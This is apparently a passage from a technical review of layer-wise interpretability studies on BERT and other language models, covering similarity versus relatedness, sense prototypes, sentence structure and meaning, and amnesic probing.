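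Scores on the three similarity sets peak at three different layers, so "layers 7 to 9" would describe the results better than the headline's emphasis on layer 7. On SimLex-999, the best score is 0.608 at layer 8, and the pooled prototypes from layer 7 reach 0.605.

The similarity half of WordSim-353 hardly separates the layers. The correlation with human ratings is 0.826 at layer 9 and 0.825 at layer 11. With only about 200 pairs, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way. Comparing two layers on the same pairs is more precise, but a difference of 0.001 is still too small to be meaningful.

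This near-tie matters because the two halves of WordSim-353 come from the same rating exercise, so they are the best-matched comparison in the experiment. The last layer does about as well as any other on both halves. A defender of the headline claim could reply, as Hill and colleagues objected, that a model can do well on the similarity half by measuring association alone.

Chronis and Erk use YP-130 to test relatedness, but its creators, Yang and Powers, presented it in a paper on word similarity. It also contains only 130 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for its score of 0.715 is roughly 0.61 to 0.79. Without it, the evidence for relatedness comes from MEN and half of WordSim-353.

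Chronis and Erk did not test whether the differences between layers are statistically significant. Each peak is the best of at least 120 combinations of layer and K, so chance may have affected which layer it falls in. A new sample of sentences would produce different clusters and might shift some peaks by a layer or so. The study covers only BERT-base, in English.

The reason for the split is also unclear. Chronis and Erk note that BERT's middle layers usually transfer best to other tasks, while the final layers are the most specialised for predicting whether one sentence follows another. That task could favour relatedness, since neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic. But the last layer is also used to predict masked words, and knowing which words can fill the same slot helps with that. This should favour similarity, or at least the paradigmatic relations that resemble it.

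### Typicality ratings

Later studies have used the same prototypes for other judgments about words. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) studied typicality in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*. People consider a robin a more typical bird than an ostrich, and the researchers checked whether the vector for "robin" is also closer to the vector for "bird".

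They took 300 Wikipedia sentences per word, pooled the prototypes from K = 1 to K = 15 and compared MaxSim with the cosine of average vectors. These are the average rank correlations with three sets of human ratings:

| Raters | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Younger British adults | 0.428 | 0.473 |
| Older British adults | 0.405 | 0.451 |
| American adults | 0.298 | 0.386 |

Of BERT-base's twelve layers, layer 1 did best with one vector per word, and layer 10 did best with several. Layers are numbered from 1 here, so layer 10 is Chronis and Erk's layer 9. The best layer therefore again moved from the bottom of the stack to the upper part, with different text and a different kind of rating. Typicality is closer to similarity than to relatedness, because a robin is a kind of bird, and the peak is within the range that Chronis and Erk found for similarity.

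Ambiguity only partly explains the gains. In the younger British adults' ratings, the correlation rose most for tools, from 0.160 to 0.366, and "tool" has more senses in WordNet than any other category word in the set. The correlation fell by 0.10 for instruments, whose category word has one sense. But it rose by 0.10 for animals, whose category word also has one sense, and by only 0.02 for birds, whose category word has six.

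### Verb classes

In *When Polysemy Matters*, Soper and Koenig (2022) tested the prototypes on 825 verbs that people had sorted into 17 broad classes, such as cooking, movement and communication. They set K for each verb to its number of verb senses in WordNet, clustered the prototypes of all the verbs together, and compared the resulting clusters with the human classes.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average vectors scored 0.398 and prototypes 0.743. For example, the average vector for "freeze" ended up among verbs of violence such as "choke" and "smash", while the word's prototypes fell into two sensible groups, one about cooking and one with "stop" and "delay". The prototypes' score rose almost continuously from the first layer to the last.

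The scoring may exaggerate the gain because, as the paper defines precision, the same verb can count as correct several times if its prototypes are in different groups. The precision part of the score adds up the correctly placed verbs in every group and divides by the number of verbs. The prototypes of a typical verb ended up in about three groups, while people put most verbs in a single class.

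This could also produce some of the rise with depth. At layer 0, a verb's prototypes probably lie close together and fall into one group, and Soper and Koenig count the verb only once in that group. At that layer, the prototypes did about as well as average vectors.

In another test, each verb had just one vector, and the prototypes lost their advantage over the average vectors. People had arranged the verbs of each broad class on a screen by similarity, and Soper and Koenig derived finer classes from these arrangements. They used MaxSim to choose the most relevant prototype for each verb. The prototypes scored 0.582 and the average vectors 0.643. This time the prototypes did better in the earlier layers than in the later ones.

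Soper and Koenig suggest that people who judge similarity without context draw on all of a word's uses, whereas sorting words into classes makes them settle on one use. A simpler explanation is that a prototype built from only some of the sentences is less precise than an average over all of them, which matters more when the differences between verbs are small. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with SimVerb-3500, where verb similarity was clearest at layer 7 and with seven clusters. Comparing "boil" with "fry" within a class of cooking verbs may be a different task from comparing verbs of all kinds.

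### Semantic features and newer models

In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) used prototypes to predict the properties people list for a word, for example that a brush has bristles. They collected up to 200 sentences per word and used five clusters at layer 8, the ninth of twelve, which had given the best score on SimLex-999.

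Using several vectors per word helped less in this test than it had with word pairs. The researchers checked whether the predicted features of two uses of a noun differed more when WordNet places their senses further apart. For their best method, the correlation was 0.41 with prototypes and 0.39 with single vectors on one set of features, and 0.41 and 0.42 on another. That may be because they trained the method to predict the same list of features from all of a word's prototypes. Every prototype of "ring", for instance, would be matched to the features people gave for the word, even if they had been thinking only of jewellery.

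The clusters were still useful for describing how a word's uses differ. For "fire", they separated destructive fires, cooking fires, gunfire, figurative uses and compounds such as "fire brigade". The distinguishing features included "weapon", "kill" and "loud" for the gunfire prototype, and "hot", "food" and "wood" for the cooking prototype.

In *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Kollias and colleagues (2025) applied K-means to newer models, with ten clusters for each token in DeBERTa-v3-large. When they replaced every hidden state in the last layer with one of its token's ten prototypes, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another fell only from 91.6% to 90.5%. They did the same with Llama 3 8B, after converting it to use context on both sides of a word, and its average score on 16 classification tasks fell from 71.6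 to 68.8.

A small set of vectors per token can thus preserve most of what the last layer contributes to such tasks. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also takes its prototypes from the last hidden layer, using up to 2,000 occurrences of each token. Both papers use that layer because they train smaller models to imitate larger ones, so neither tests whether similarity would be easier to read from earlier layers.

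## Other tests of whether similarity and relatedness peak at different depths

In BERT-base, Chronis and Erk found that similarity was clearest at layer 7 (the eighth of twelve) and relatedness at the last layer. If this split reflects how language models work, it should also appear with other methods, models and languages. Later studies offer some evidence that similarity peaks in the upper-middle layers, but much less that relatedness peaks late.

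### Swapping words within a sentence

In *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, Ferret (2021) compared words without prototypes or human ratings. One test sentence begins "Since the 1946 disaster there have been 15 tsunami". Ferret replaced "disaster" with "catastrophe", a synonym, and then with "misfortune", a more general word. At ELMo's layer 1, the first of its two LSTM layers, the cosine similarity to "disaster" was 0.89 for "catastrophe" and 0.55 for "misfortune". The rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the difference must come mainly from the nouns.

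The full test used 5,241 nouns and 41,079 sentences from SemCor, a collection in which annotators marked each word's WordNet sense. For each noun, Ferret ranked its WordNet relatives together with its ten nearest neighbours from skip-gram, a version of word2vec, leaving out neighbours already on the WordNet list. Ferret considers these neighbours more likely to be in a syntagmatic relation with the noun. The table shows how often, in per cent, each kind of word came first in BERT-base:

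| Kind of word | Random ranking | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 5.3 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 35.1 |
| More general word | 6.7 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| More specific word | 14.5 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Word with the same more general word | 29.5 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
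| Skip-gram neighbour | 44.0 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 33.5 |

Synonyms do best at layer 8, which Chronis and Erk number as layer 7. Above that layer, synonyms lose 1.6 points and skip-gram neighbours gain 1.2, which fits the pattern of similarity peaking first and relatedness later. But skip-gram neighbours do best at layer 1, and the larger change across all the layers is in the opposite direction, from looser relations towards synonyms.

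Ferret reports that layers that favour synonyms do worse on skip-gram neighbours. The scoring makes this result more likely, because the percentages in each column add up to 100%, so when one kind of word gains, at least one other must lose. Ferret reports the same trade-off for ELMo, but ELMo's figures don't show it. From its input vectors to its top layer, synonyms fell from 30.9% to 26.9% and skip-gram neighbours fell from 46.6% to 42.5%, while the other three kinds of word gained.

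The skip-gram neighbours are also a rough stand-in for relatedness. They include "capability" for "ability", which WordNet doesn't list as a synonym, and "farming" for "agriculture", which it lists under a different sense. They also include antonyms such as "inaction" for "action".

In a second test, Ferret averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences and used them to rerank each noun's ten nearest skip-gram neighbours. Ferret again places BERT's best results around layer 8 and notes that this agrees with Chronis and Erk. But synonyms came first most often at layer 12 (21.9%, compared with 21.4% at layer 8), so this test gives little reason to prefer layer 8 for similarity.

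### Two uses of the same word

*Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) seems at first to show a late peak for relatedness. The study tested BETO, a twelve-layer Spanish version of BERT, on 812 pairs of short sentences containing 102 ambiguous nouns, such as "aceite" (oil) in phrases for olive oil, cooking oil and motor oil. It also had 131 native speakers rate how related the noun's two uses were, from 1 ("totally unrelated") to 5 ("same meaning").

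For each layer, the researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in the average ratings explained by the cosine distance between the two uses. R² was highest at the last layer, layer 12, where it was 0.36. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first seven layers, and R² was already 0.35 at layer 7.

These ratings also measure a different kind of relatedness from MEN or WordSim-353. The top of the scale means that two uses have the same meaning, so the ratings are closer to similarity. A pair like "car" and "petrol" can't occur, because both sentences always contain the same noun. The study also had only one kind of rating, so it couldn't have found separate peaks for similarity and relatedness.

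Rivière and colleagues tested twelve models and found that the shape of the curve above the middle layers depends on the model. The fit to human ratings rose and then levelled off in the BERT and RoBERTa families, but in the ALBERT family it rose and then fell in the final layers. They couldn't test generative models with these sentences, because Spanish modifiers usually follow the noun and a generative model can't attend to later words.

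In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found a plateau that starts even lower. They chose 138 common English words that can be nouns or verbs, and five people rated how similar each word's two uses were on a scale from 0 to 2, with "ring" scoring 0 and "aim" scoring 2. The researchers averaged each word's noun vectors and verb vectors separately, then compared the two averages by cosine.

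In BERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-R (another multilingual masked model), the correlation with the ratings rose until about layer 4 of 12 and then stayed level. In a later thesis, Li concludes that BERT's upper layers best reflect human judgment. Because the correlation is level after layer 4, it supports only the weaker claim that the lowest layers do worse. The ratings may also be too coarse to show small differences between layers, since 40 of the 138 words have the maximum rating.

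### Named relations in newer models

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested three newer models. ModernBERT-large is a masked model and Llama 3.1 8B a generative one. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which also learns to fill in masked words using both sides of the text. The researchers took nouns from SemCor and trained a probe to name the relation between two of them. For each relation r, the probe learns a grid of weights W_r and computes

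score(r) = **w** · W_r**v**

where **w** and **v** are the two nouns' vectors. It chooses the relation with the highest score. The two nouns always came from different sentences, and the test nouns were new to the probe.

The next table gives F1 scores for the final layer. F1 is high only if the probe finds most pairs in a relation and is usually right when it predicts that relation. Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so 0 means the probe did no better than it would with random vectors.

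| Relation of the second noun to the first | Example | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general word | robin, bird | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| More specific word | bird, robin | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole | leg, body | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part | body, leg | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | coach, bus | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | day, night | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

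Cao and colleagues treat the first four relations as relatedness and synonymy as similarity, and conclude that the models capture relatedness better. That would fit a final layer specialised in relatedness, but it depends on classifying pairs like "robin" and "bird" as related rather than similar. Ferret groups more general words with synonyms, as the stronger cases of similarity. Hill and colleagues likewise estimated similarity from closeness in WordNet. Parts and wholes are better examples of relatedness without similarity, and they also score higher than synonyms in all three models.

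Scores from the final layer can't show where each relation peaks. Cao and colleagues also divided each model's layers into four groups, averaged the vectors within each group and trained new probes on the averages. Chronis and Erk's two peaks, scaled to model depth, would fall in the third and fourth groups, so this comparison could reveal a similar split. Cao and colleagues chart the results but draw no conclusion about where similarity or relatedness is clearest.

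In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared every layer of the generative models Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They put pairs of words into prompts such as "Consider A and B together", averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and trained linear probes to recognise synonyms, antonyms, and more general and more specific words. The peak layers for these relations followed no consistent order across the models.

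They also report that the information is centred in the middle layers, based on the average layer number weighted by accuracy. That average changes little with how accuracy varies across layers. If accuracy rose steadily from 60% at the bottom to 80% at the top, the weighted average would still be only about 52% of the way up. For synonyms in Llama, accuracy averaged 72% over all layers and peaked at 74%, so it is nearly flat across layers and the weighted average has to fall near the middle.

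All four relations are paradigmatic, unlike the relation between "car" and "petrol", so the study doesn't directly test whether similarity and relatedness peak at different depths. Its results do show no sign of a special layer for synonyms. None of these studies of generative models compares human ratings of similarity and relatedness layer by layer.

### Absorbing the surrounding words

Ferret's explanation for ELMo is that a word's vector takes in more of its context at higher layers, and that a word's relation to its context is syntagmatic. In "She filled the car with petrol", attention can mix some of "petrol" into the vector for "car", and vice versa. If this happens in many sentences, the two words' vectors move closer together.

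Here is an invented example. Before any mixing, "car" is at (1, 0, 0), "petrol" at (0, 1, 0) and "bike" at (0.8, 0, 0.6). "Car" and "petrol" absorb each other, while "bike" absorbs "helmet", at (0, 0, 1):

| Share of the vector that comes from context | Cosine of "car" and "bike" | Cosine of "car" and "petrol" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.72 |

With more mixing, the related pair overtakes the similar one.

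Cao and colleagues' removal tests offer some support. They either hid the target word or disrupted attention so that the word's vector no longer carried useful context, and then retrained the probes. In ModernBERT, hiding the word lowered the score for wholes by 0.03 on average, while removing the context lowered it by 0.13. For synonyms, the losses were 0.05 and 0.06. LLaDA gave similar results, so in both models the vectors' information about part–whole relations seems to come mainly from context. In Llama, however, hiding the word lowered the scores for both wholes and synonyms more than removing the context did.

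Two other findings count against the explanation. Voita and colleagues found that their masked model recovers the identity of the input word in its top layers. If BERT does the same, the influence of context should be strongest somewhat below the top, and relatedness should peak there instead of at the last layer. In Ferret's first test, both nouns sit in the same sentence and can absorb information from the same neighbouring words. Absorption should then bring both synonyms and loosely related words closer to the original noun, so it doesn't readily explain why synonyms lose ground after layer 8.

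### Rival explanations

The split could come from the rating sets, since SimLex-999 and MEN differ in their words as well as in their instructions to raters. The split nearly disappears in WordSim-353, whose two halves come from the same rating exercise, and this is probably the strongest evidence for that explanation.

Part of speech is less likely to be the cause, because the split also appears between SimVerb-3500 and YP-130, both of which contain only verbs. But YP-130 is a doubtful test of relatedness.

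The way researchers combine a word's vectors also matters, since clustering them moved BERT-base's peak for similarity from the lower layers to the upper half. Ferret's first test uses neither averages nor clusters, and it still found an upper-middle peak for synonyms, which suggests that clustering alone didn't create the upper-half peak for similarity. Relatedness has no comparable check, and at the last layer MaxSim might favour uses of two words that come from texts on the same topic.

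Anisotropy could also affect the result, but only if it changes the ranking of the word pairs. The few dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found could change that ranking, perhaps more at some layers than at others.

Changing the measure can shift the balance between similarity and relatedness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared cosine with Spearman's rank correlation between the numbers in two words' vectors, which a few large numbers can't dominate. These are the correlations with human ratings for a generative model:

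| Measure | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MTurk-771 (mainly relatedness) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.016 |

The gap between the two rating sets shrank by more than half between the two rows, even though the model's vectors were the same in both. Differences between BERT's layers on such sets are often no larger than this change.

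Cosine can also miss a relation that a probe finds easily. Diera and Scherp found that, in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, synonyms and antonyms had almost the same average cosine, although a probe on Llama recognised antonyms with up to 98% accuracy.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The best test would use the same word pairs for both kinds of rating, so that differences in vocabulary or part of speech couldn't make similarity and relatedness peak at different depths. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) uses such a set, with 659 pairs that people rated for both.

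Because the two kinds of rating overlap, researchers would also need to separate their effects at each layer. One way is a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation of a layer's cosines with similarity ratings, b is their correlation with relatedness ratings, and c is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If a is 0.60, b is 0.50 and c is 0.65, the partial correlation for similarity is 0.42. Exchanging a and b gives 0.18 for relatedness. The layer's cosines therefore mostly track similarity, even though the two raw correlations are close.

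Repeating the calculation with averages, clusters and swapped words would show whether the peaks depend on how researchers combine the vectors. Standardising the vectors would test whether anisotropy affects the peaks. Resampling both the word pairs and the sentences would show how far each peak moves by chance.

To test whether deeper vectors favour relatedness because they absorb neighbouring words, researchers could collect new sentences for "car" that mention neither petrol nor anything closely associated with it, and do the same for the other words. If absorption is the cause, the relatedness score should fall most at the last layer. If the score stays the same, the model must have learned the association in training and stored it with the word itself. For a generative model, each sentence would have to appear twice, as in Liu and colleagues' test of Llama 2.

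## Matched sentences and removal experiments

In most of the tests so far, researchers read information from the vectors of single words. To learn more about whole sentences, they compare sentences that share only their structure or only their meaning. They also remove one component from the hidden states and measure what is lost, which gives more evidence about what a model does with the information.

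### Sentences that share structure or meaning

Acevedo and colleagues combined the two designs in their study of DeepSeek-V3. They started with about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, which chatbots had written to fit 96 part-of-speech sequences. They paired each sentence with a "syntax twin" that had the same sequence but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". On average, twins shared about a tenth of their words.

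To study meaning, they paired each sentence with a paraphrase that had a different structure. "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They also had chatbots translate every sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

The researchers built each sentence's vector in two ways. They concatenated the hidden states of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves token order, and they separately averaged them, which discards it. They used the last six tokens for syntax twins and the last three for paraphrases.

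### Comparing neighbours

The researchers tested whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have partners that are neighbours in the other. They didn't directly measure the distance between a sentence and its partner.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the nearest neighbour of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" among the original sentences is "The old sailor slept in a barn", whose twin is "A small boat sank near a harbour". The researchers would rank all the twins by their distance from the traveler sentence's twin, the fox sentence, and look up the rank of the boat sentence. A rank of 1 means that the boat sentence is the fox sentence's nearest neighbour among the twins.

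Let r_B(i) be the rank found this way for sentence i, and r_A(i) the rank found by starting from the twins and looking up the originals. With N sentences in each set,

similarity = 1 − (1 / N²) Σᵢ (r_A(i) + r_B(i))

If the two sets have nothing in common, the average rank is about N/2 and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is almost exactly 1. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, so many matches can be imperfect even when the score is high. Because the measure uses only ranks, it doesn't change when the same vector is added to every sentence in a set, which removes one common source of anisotropy.

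### The layer profiles

| What the pairs share | Tokens concatenated | Tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Above 0.7 at every layer | Lower, but above 0.4 at every layer |
| Meaning | Low in the early layers, high in the central ones | Similar shape, with higher values |

Averaging discards word order, which makes the shared structure of syntax twins harder to detect and the shared meaning of paraphrases easier. Syntax twins have the same part of speech at each position, and concatenation lines these positions up. In paraphrases, the matching words are usually in different positions. For example, "rules" is the last word of one sentence above and the second word of the other.

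Six input embeddings in order contain much of the information about the part-of-speech sequence before any layer has combined the words. The high syntactic similarity in the lowest layers therefore doesn't show that the model has already computed the structure of the sentence.

The rise in paraphrase similarity is harder to explain by shared words alone. Paraphrases share some words with the original, but the translations mostly don't, and the translations' similarity profiles have much the same shape. Similarity dropped clearly only at the last layer, which prepares the model's output.

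Still, this is a fairly easy test of meaning. The other sentences are mostly about different things, so a vector that captured only the topic could do well. Denning and colleagues included sentences with the roles reversed and found that sentence vectors depended only weakly on who did what to whom.

Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results for syntax. Gemma 3 differed on meaning, with paraphrase similarity peaking much earlier than in the other two models and then falling to its lowest point in the network. Sentence meaning is therefore not reliably located in the central layers, even among generative models.

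### Which layer gives the best sentence vector

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested sentence vectors from every layer of several models on 32 practical tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. The models included BERT and the generative models Pythia and Llama 3. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

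They connect this to how compressed the vectors are at each layer. If pᵢ is the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along their ith main direction, the entropy of a text's vectors is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy S is 0 when all the vectors lie along one direction and log 4, or about 1.39, when they spread evenly over four. In Pythia, entropy dips in the middle layers, but in BERT it stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of generative models discard noise and keep what matters for the tasks.

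Rizwan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their models, which include Gemma 3. Scores on several kinds of task stagnated or fell between 40% and 60% of the way up the layers, where entropy was lowest. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the very last. So vectors can be highly compressed without representing meaning especially well.

The two studies used different models and partly different tasks. Rizwan and colleagues saw the dip in classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, but not in clustering or reranking, which were among the tasks Skean and colleagues used. Gemma 3's dip in paraphrase similarity also fits Rizwan and colleagues' account. The last layer is a poor default in both studies, but they don't support one best depth for all generative models.

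In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) studied where sentence vectors change rather than where they work best. They ran the texts of 30 tasks through 31 models. At each layer, they found the main directions in which the texts' vectors vary, then measured how far these directions turned from one layer to the next. They also counted how many of each text's 20 nearest neighbours stayed the same between adjacent layers.

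| Kind of model | Average depth of the sharpest turn | Change in neighbour overlap, first to last third |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models that use context on both sides | 56% | +0.015 |
| Embedding models built from generative ones | 89% | +0.144 |
| Generative models | 78% | +0.121 |

In the second column, neighbourhoods become more stable towards the top in models with a generative design. That is more consistent with the late peaks Rizwan and colleagues found than with a peak in the middle. But a sharp turn doesn't necessarily mean a good sentence vector, and individual models vary widely around the averages. In the first group, the sharpest turn came 8% of the way up in one model and 99% of the way up in another. It came at 38% in GPT-2 and 89% in GPT-2 XL, which has the same design but more layers.

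Jiang and colleagues also removed whole layers from five models and reran three tasks, always keeping the first three and last three layers. Removing 15% of the other layers lowered scores by 5.9% on average when the layers were chosen at random and by 14.8% when the deepest ones were removed. Scores fell by only 2.4% when the removed layers were those whose groups of neighbouring texts already resembled the final layer's. Some layers are therefore fairly dispensable for these tasks. However, only one of the five models was an ordinary generative model, and the advantage of choosing layers by this resemblance rather than at random was clearest in models that use context on both sides.

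### Removing a component from a sentence

Acevedo and colleagues needed separate vectors for structure and meaning before they could remove either from a sentence vector. For structure, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence and called the result a syntax centroid. These sentences differ in meaning, so averaging should cancel out most of the meaning and leave the shared structure. The meaning centroid is the average of the vectors of the sentence's six translations, which share its meaning but not its wording.

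They then removed the part of the sentence vector **x** that points in the direction of the centroid **c**:

**x**′ = **x** − ((**x** · **c**) / |**c**|²) **c**

If **x** is (3, 4) and the centroid **c** is (5, 0), then **x** · **c** is 15 and |**c**|² is 25. The part to remove is (15/25) × (5, 0) = (3, 0), which leaves (0, 4), a vector at right angles to the centroid.

Subtracting the whole centroid would be a mistake. In the early layers, a sentence vector may have almost nothing in common with the vector of its Spanish translation. Subtracting the Spanish vector from both the sentence and its paraphrase would then add the same new component to both, making them look more alike.

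Removing the syntax centroid took away much of the similarity between syntax twins, and removing the meaning centroid did the same for paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of a different sentence or sequence, which usually had a smaller effect. With concatenated tokens, however, removing the wrong centroid also took away much of the syntactic similarity in the middle layers, and the researchers could not explain why.

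They also tested the altered vectors on two tasks. In one, a linear classifier had to identify a sentence's part-of-speech sequence out of the 96. In the other, they checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest by cosine. These are the scores for DeepSeek-V3:

| Component removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
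| Another sentence's meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The sentence's syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sequence's syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Each number is the best score at any layer, so the table doesn't show where in the network the removal matters most.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.10 is striking, but the design of the test partly explains it. The researchers trained the classifier on intact vectors, then tested it, without retraining, on vectors from which they had removed the component that points towards the right answer. A classifier trained on the altered vectors might learn to recognise a sequence by its missing direction, since each altered vector is at right angles to its own centroid. The result shows that the original classifier relied heavily on the removed direction, but the altered vectors may still contain information about the sequence.

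The meaning centroid is a less complete summary. With it removed, the model's vectors still rank the right paraphrase among the top three in two-thirds of cases. Even in the central layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the sentence vectors' squared length. The rest may include aspects of syntax and meaning that an average can't capture.

### Why the two removals differ

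Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between syntax twins, and removing the centroid of an unrelated sentence had about the same small effect. But removing syntax noticeably lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on structure, such as a noun's position relative to the verb, while structure can remain without meaning. They see this as compatible with the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous part of language.

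A simpler explanation is that a syntax centroid may contain some meaning. The sentences that share a sequence with "We must carefully observe the rules" include "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". All of them describe a person who may, must or will do something in a certain manner. Averaging cancels details that differ between the sentences, such as the rules and the newcomers, but keeps this shared meaning, so removing the syntax centroid probably removes it too. The meaning centroid comes from six languages with different grammars, so it should contain much less English syntax.

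The asymmetry also depends on the measure. In the table, removing syntax improved the paraphrase search score from 0.85 to 0.90. The score also rose in the other two models, from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2 and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma 3. Removing syntax therefore appears to harm meaning by the neighbour measure but not by paraphrase search. The search may improve because, without syntax, a sentence no longer lies close to unrelated sentences with a similar structure. Each search score comes from a single run, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

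The test sentences limit the conclusion further. They are all English statements of at most ten words, written by chatbots. A part-of-speech sequence also only approximates a syntax tree. Long sentences with several clauses, where structure and meaning interact more, could give a different result.

### Whether BERT uses what a probe can read

Acevedo and colleagues changed vectors after extracting them from DeepSeek-V3, so the model never processed the changed versions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed information from BERT-base's hidden states and then had BERT predict words from what was left. If removing the information worsens the predictions more than removing something arbitrary does, BERT was probably using it.

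Their removal method trains a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and deletes the directions the classifier relies on. It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, which it normally got right about 94% of the time:

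| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
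| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show that a probe can locate the start and end of phrases quite accurately, but deleting that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal (a rank correlation of 0.085), although six points are too few to establish much.

The top row is much weaker evidence. Deleting 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and random deletion did almost as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two gentler methods. Mean projection resembles the removal of centroids. It takes the average vector of the words with a given label, subtracts the average of all other words, and deletes that one direction, once for each label. LEACE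 comes with a mathematical proof that it removes all the information a linear classifier could use. The scores are again the percentage of words BERT got right:

| Property removed | Original method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

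For the two newer methods, deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but far less than the original figures suggest. In this rerun, the original method lowered accuracy less than random deletion did for two of the three properties, so it could not have shown on its own that BERT used them.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to nearly 97% for every property with the newer methods, but reached only 87% for dependencies with the original method, which suggests that the original method had also deleted other information.

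Removing part-of-speech information mainly hurt BERT's predictions of grammatical words. When Elazar and colleagues masked each word and removed coarse part of speech, accuracy dropped from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where the text had "and", "of" and "a".

### Where removal does the most harm

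Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at one layer at a time and ran the later layers on the result. When the word was masked, removing coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 of 12 and at layer 12, although probes could detect it accurately only towards the top. Removing named-entity information did the most harm at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries did the most harm between layers 5 and 7.

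The results were very different when BERT could see the word. Removing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered prediction accuracy by 41 percentage points, although a probe could identify part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. This contradicts the idea that part of speech belongs to the early layers, at least as a claim about where BERT depends on it. In some other layers, removing a property slightly improved the predictions.

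Part of the explanation may be that later layers can rebuild the missing information, presumably from the word itself. When the word was visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it higher up lowered accuracy by 17 to 46. Later layers couldn't rebuild it when the word was masked. After removal at layer 2, probes on the layers above reached at most 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label.

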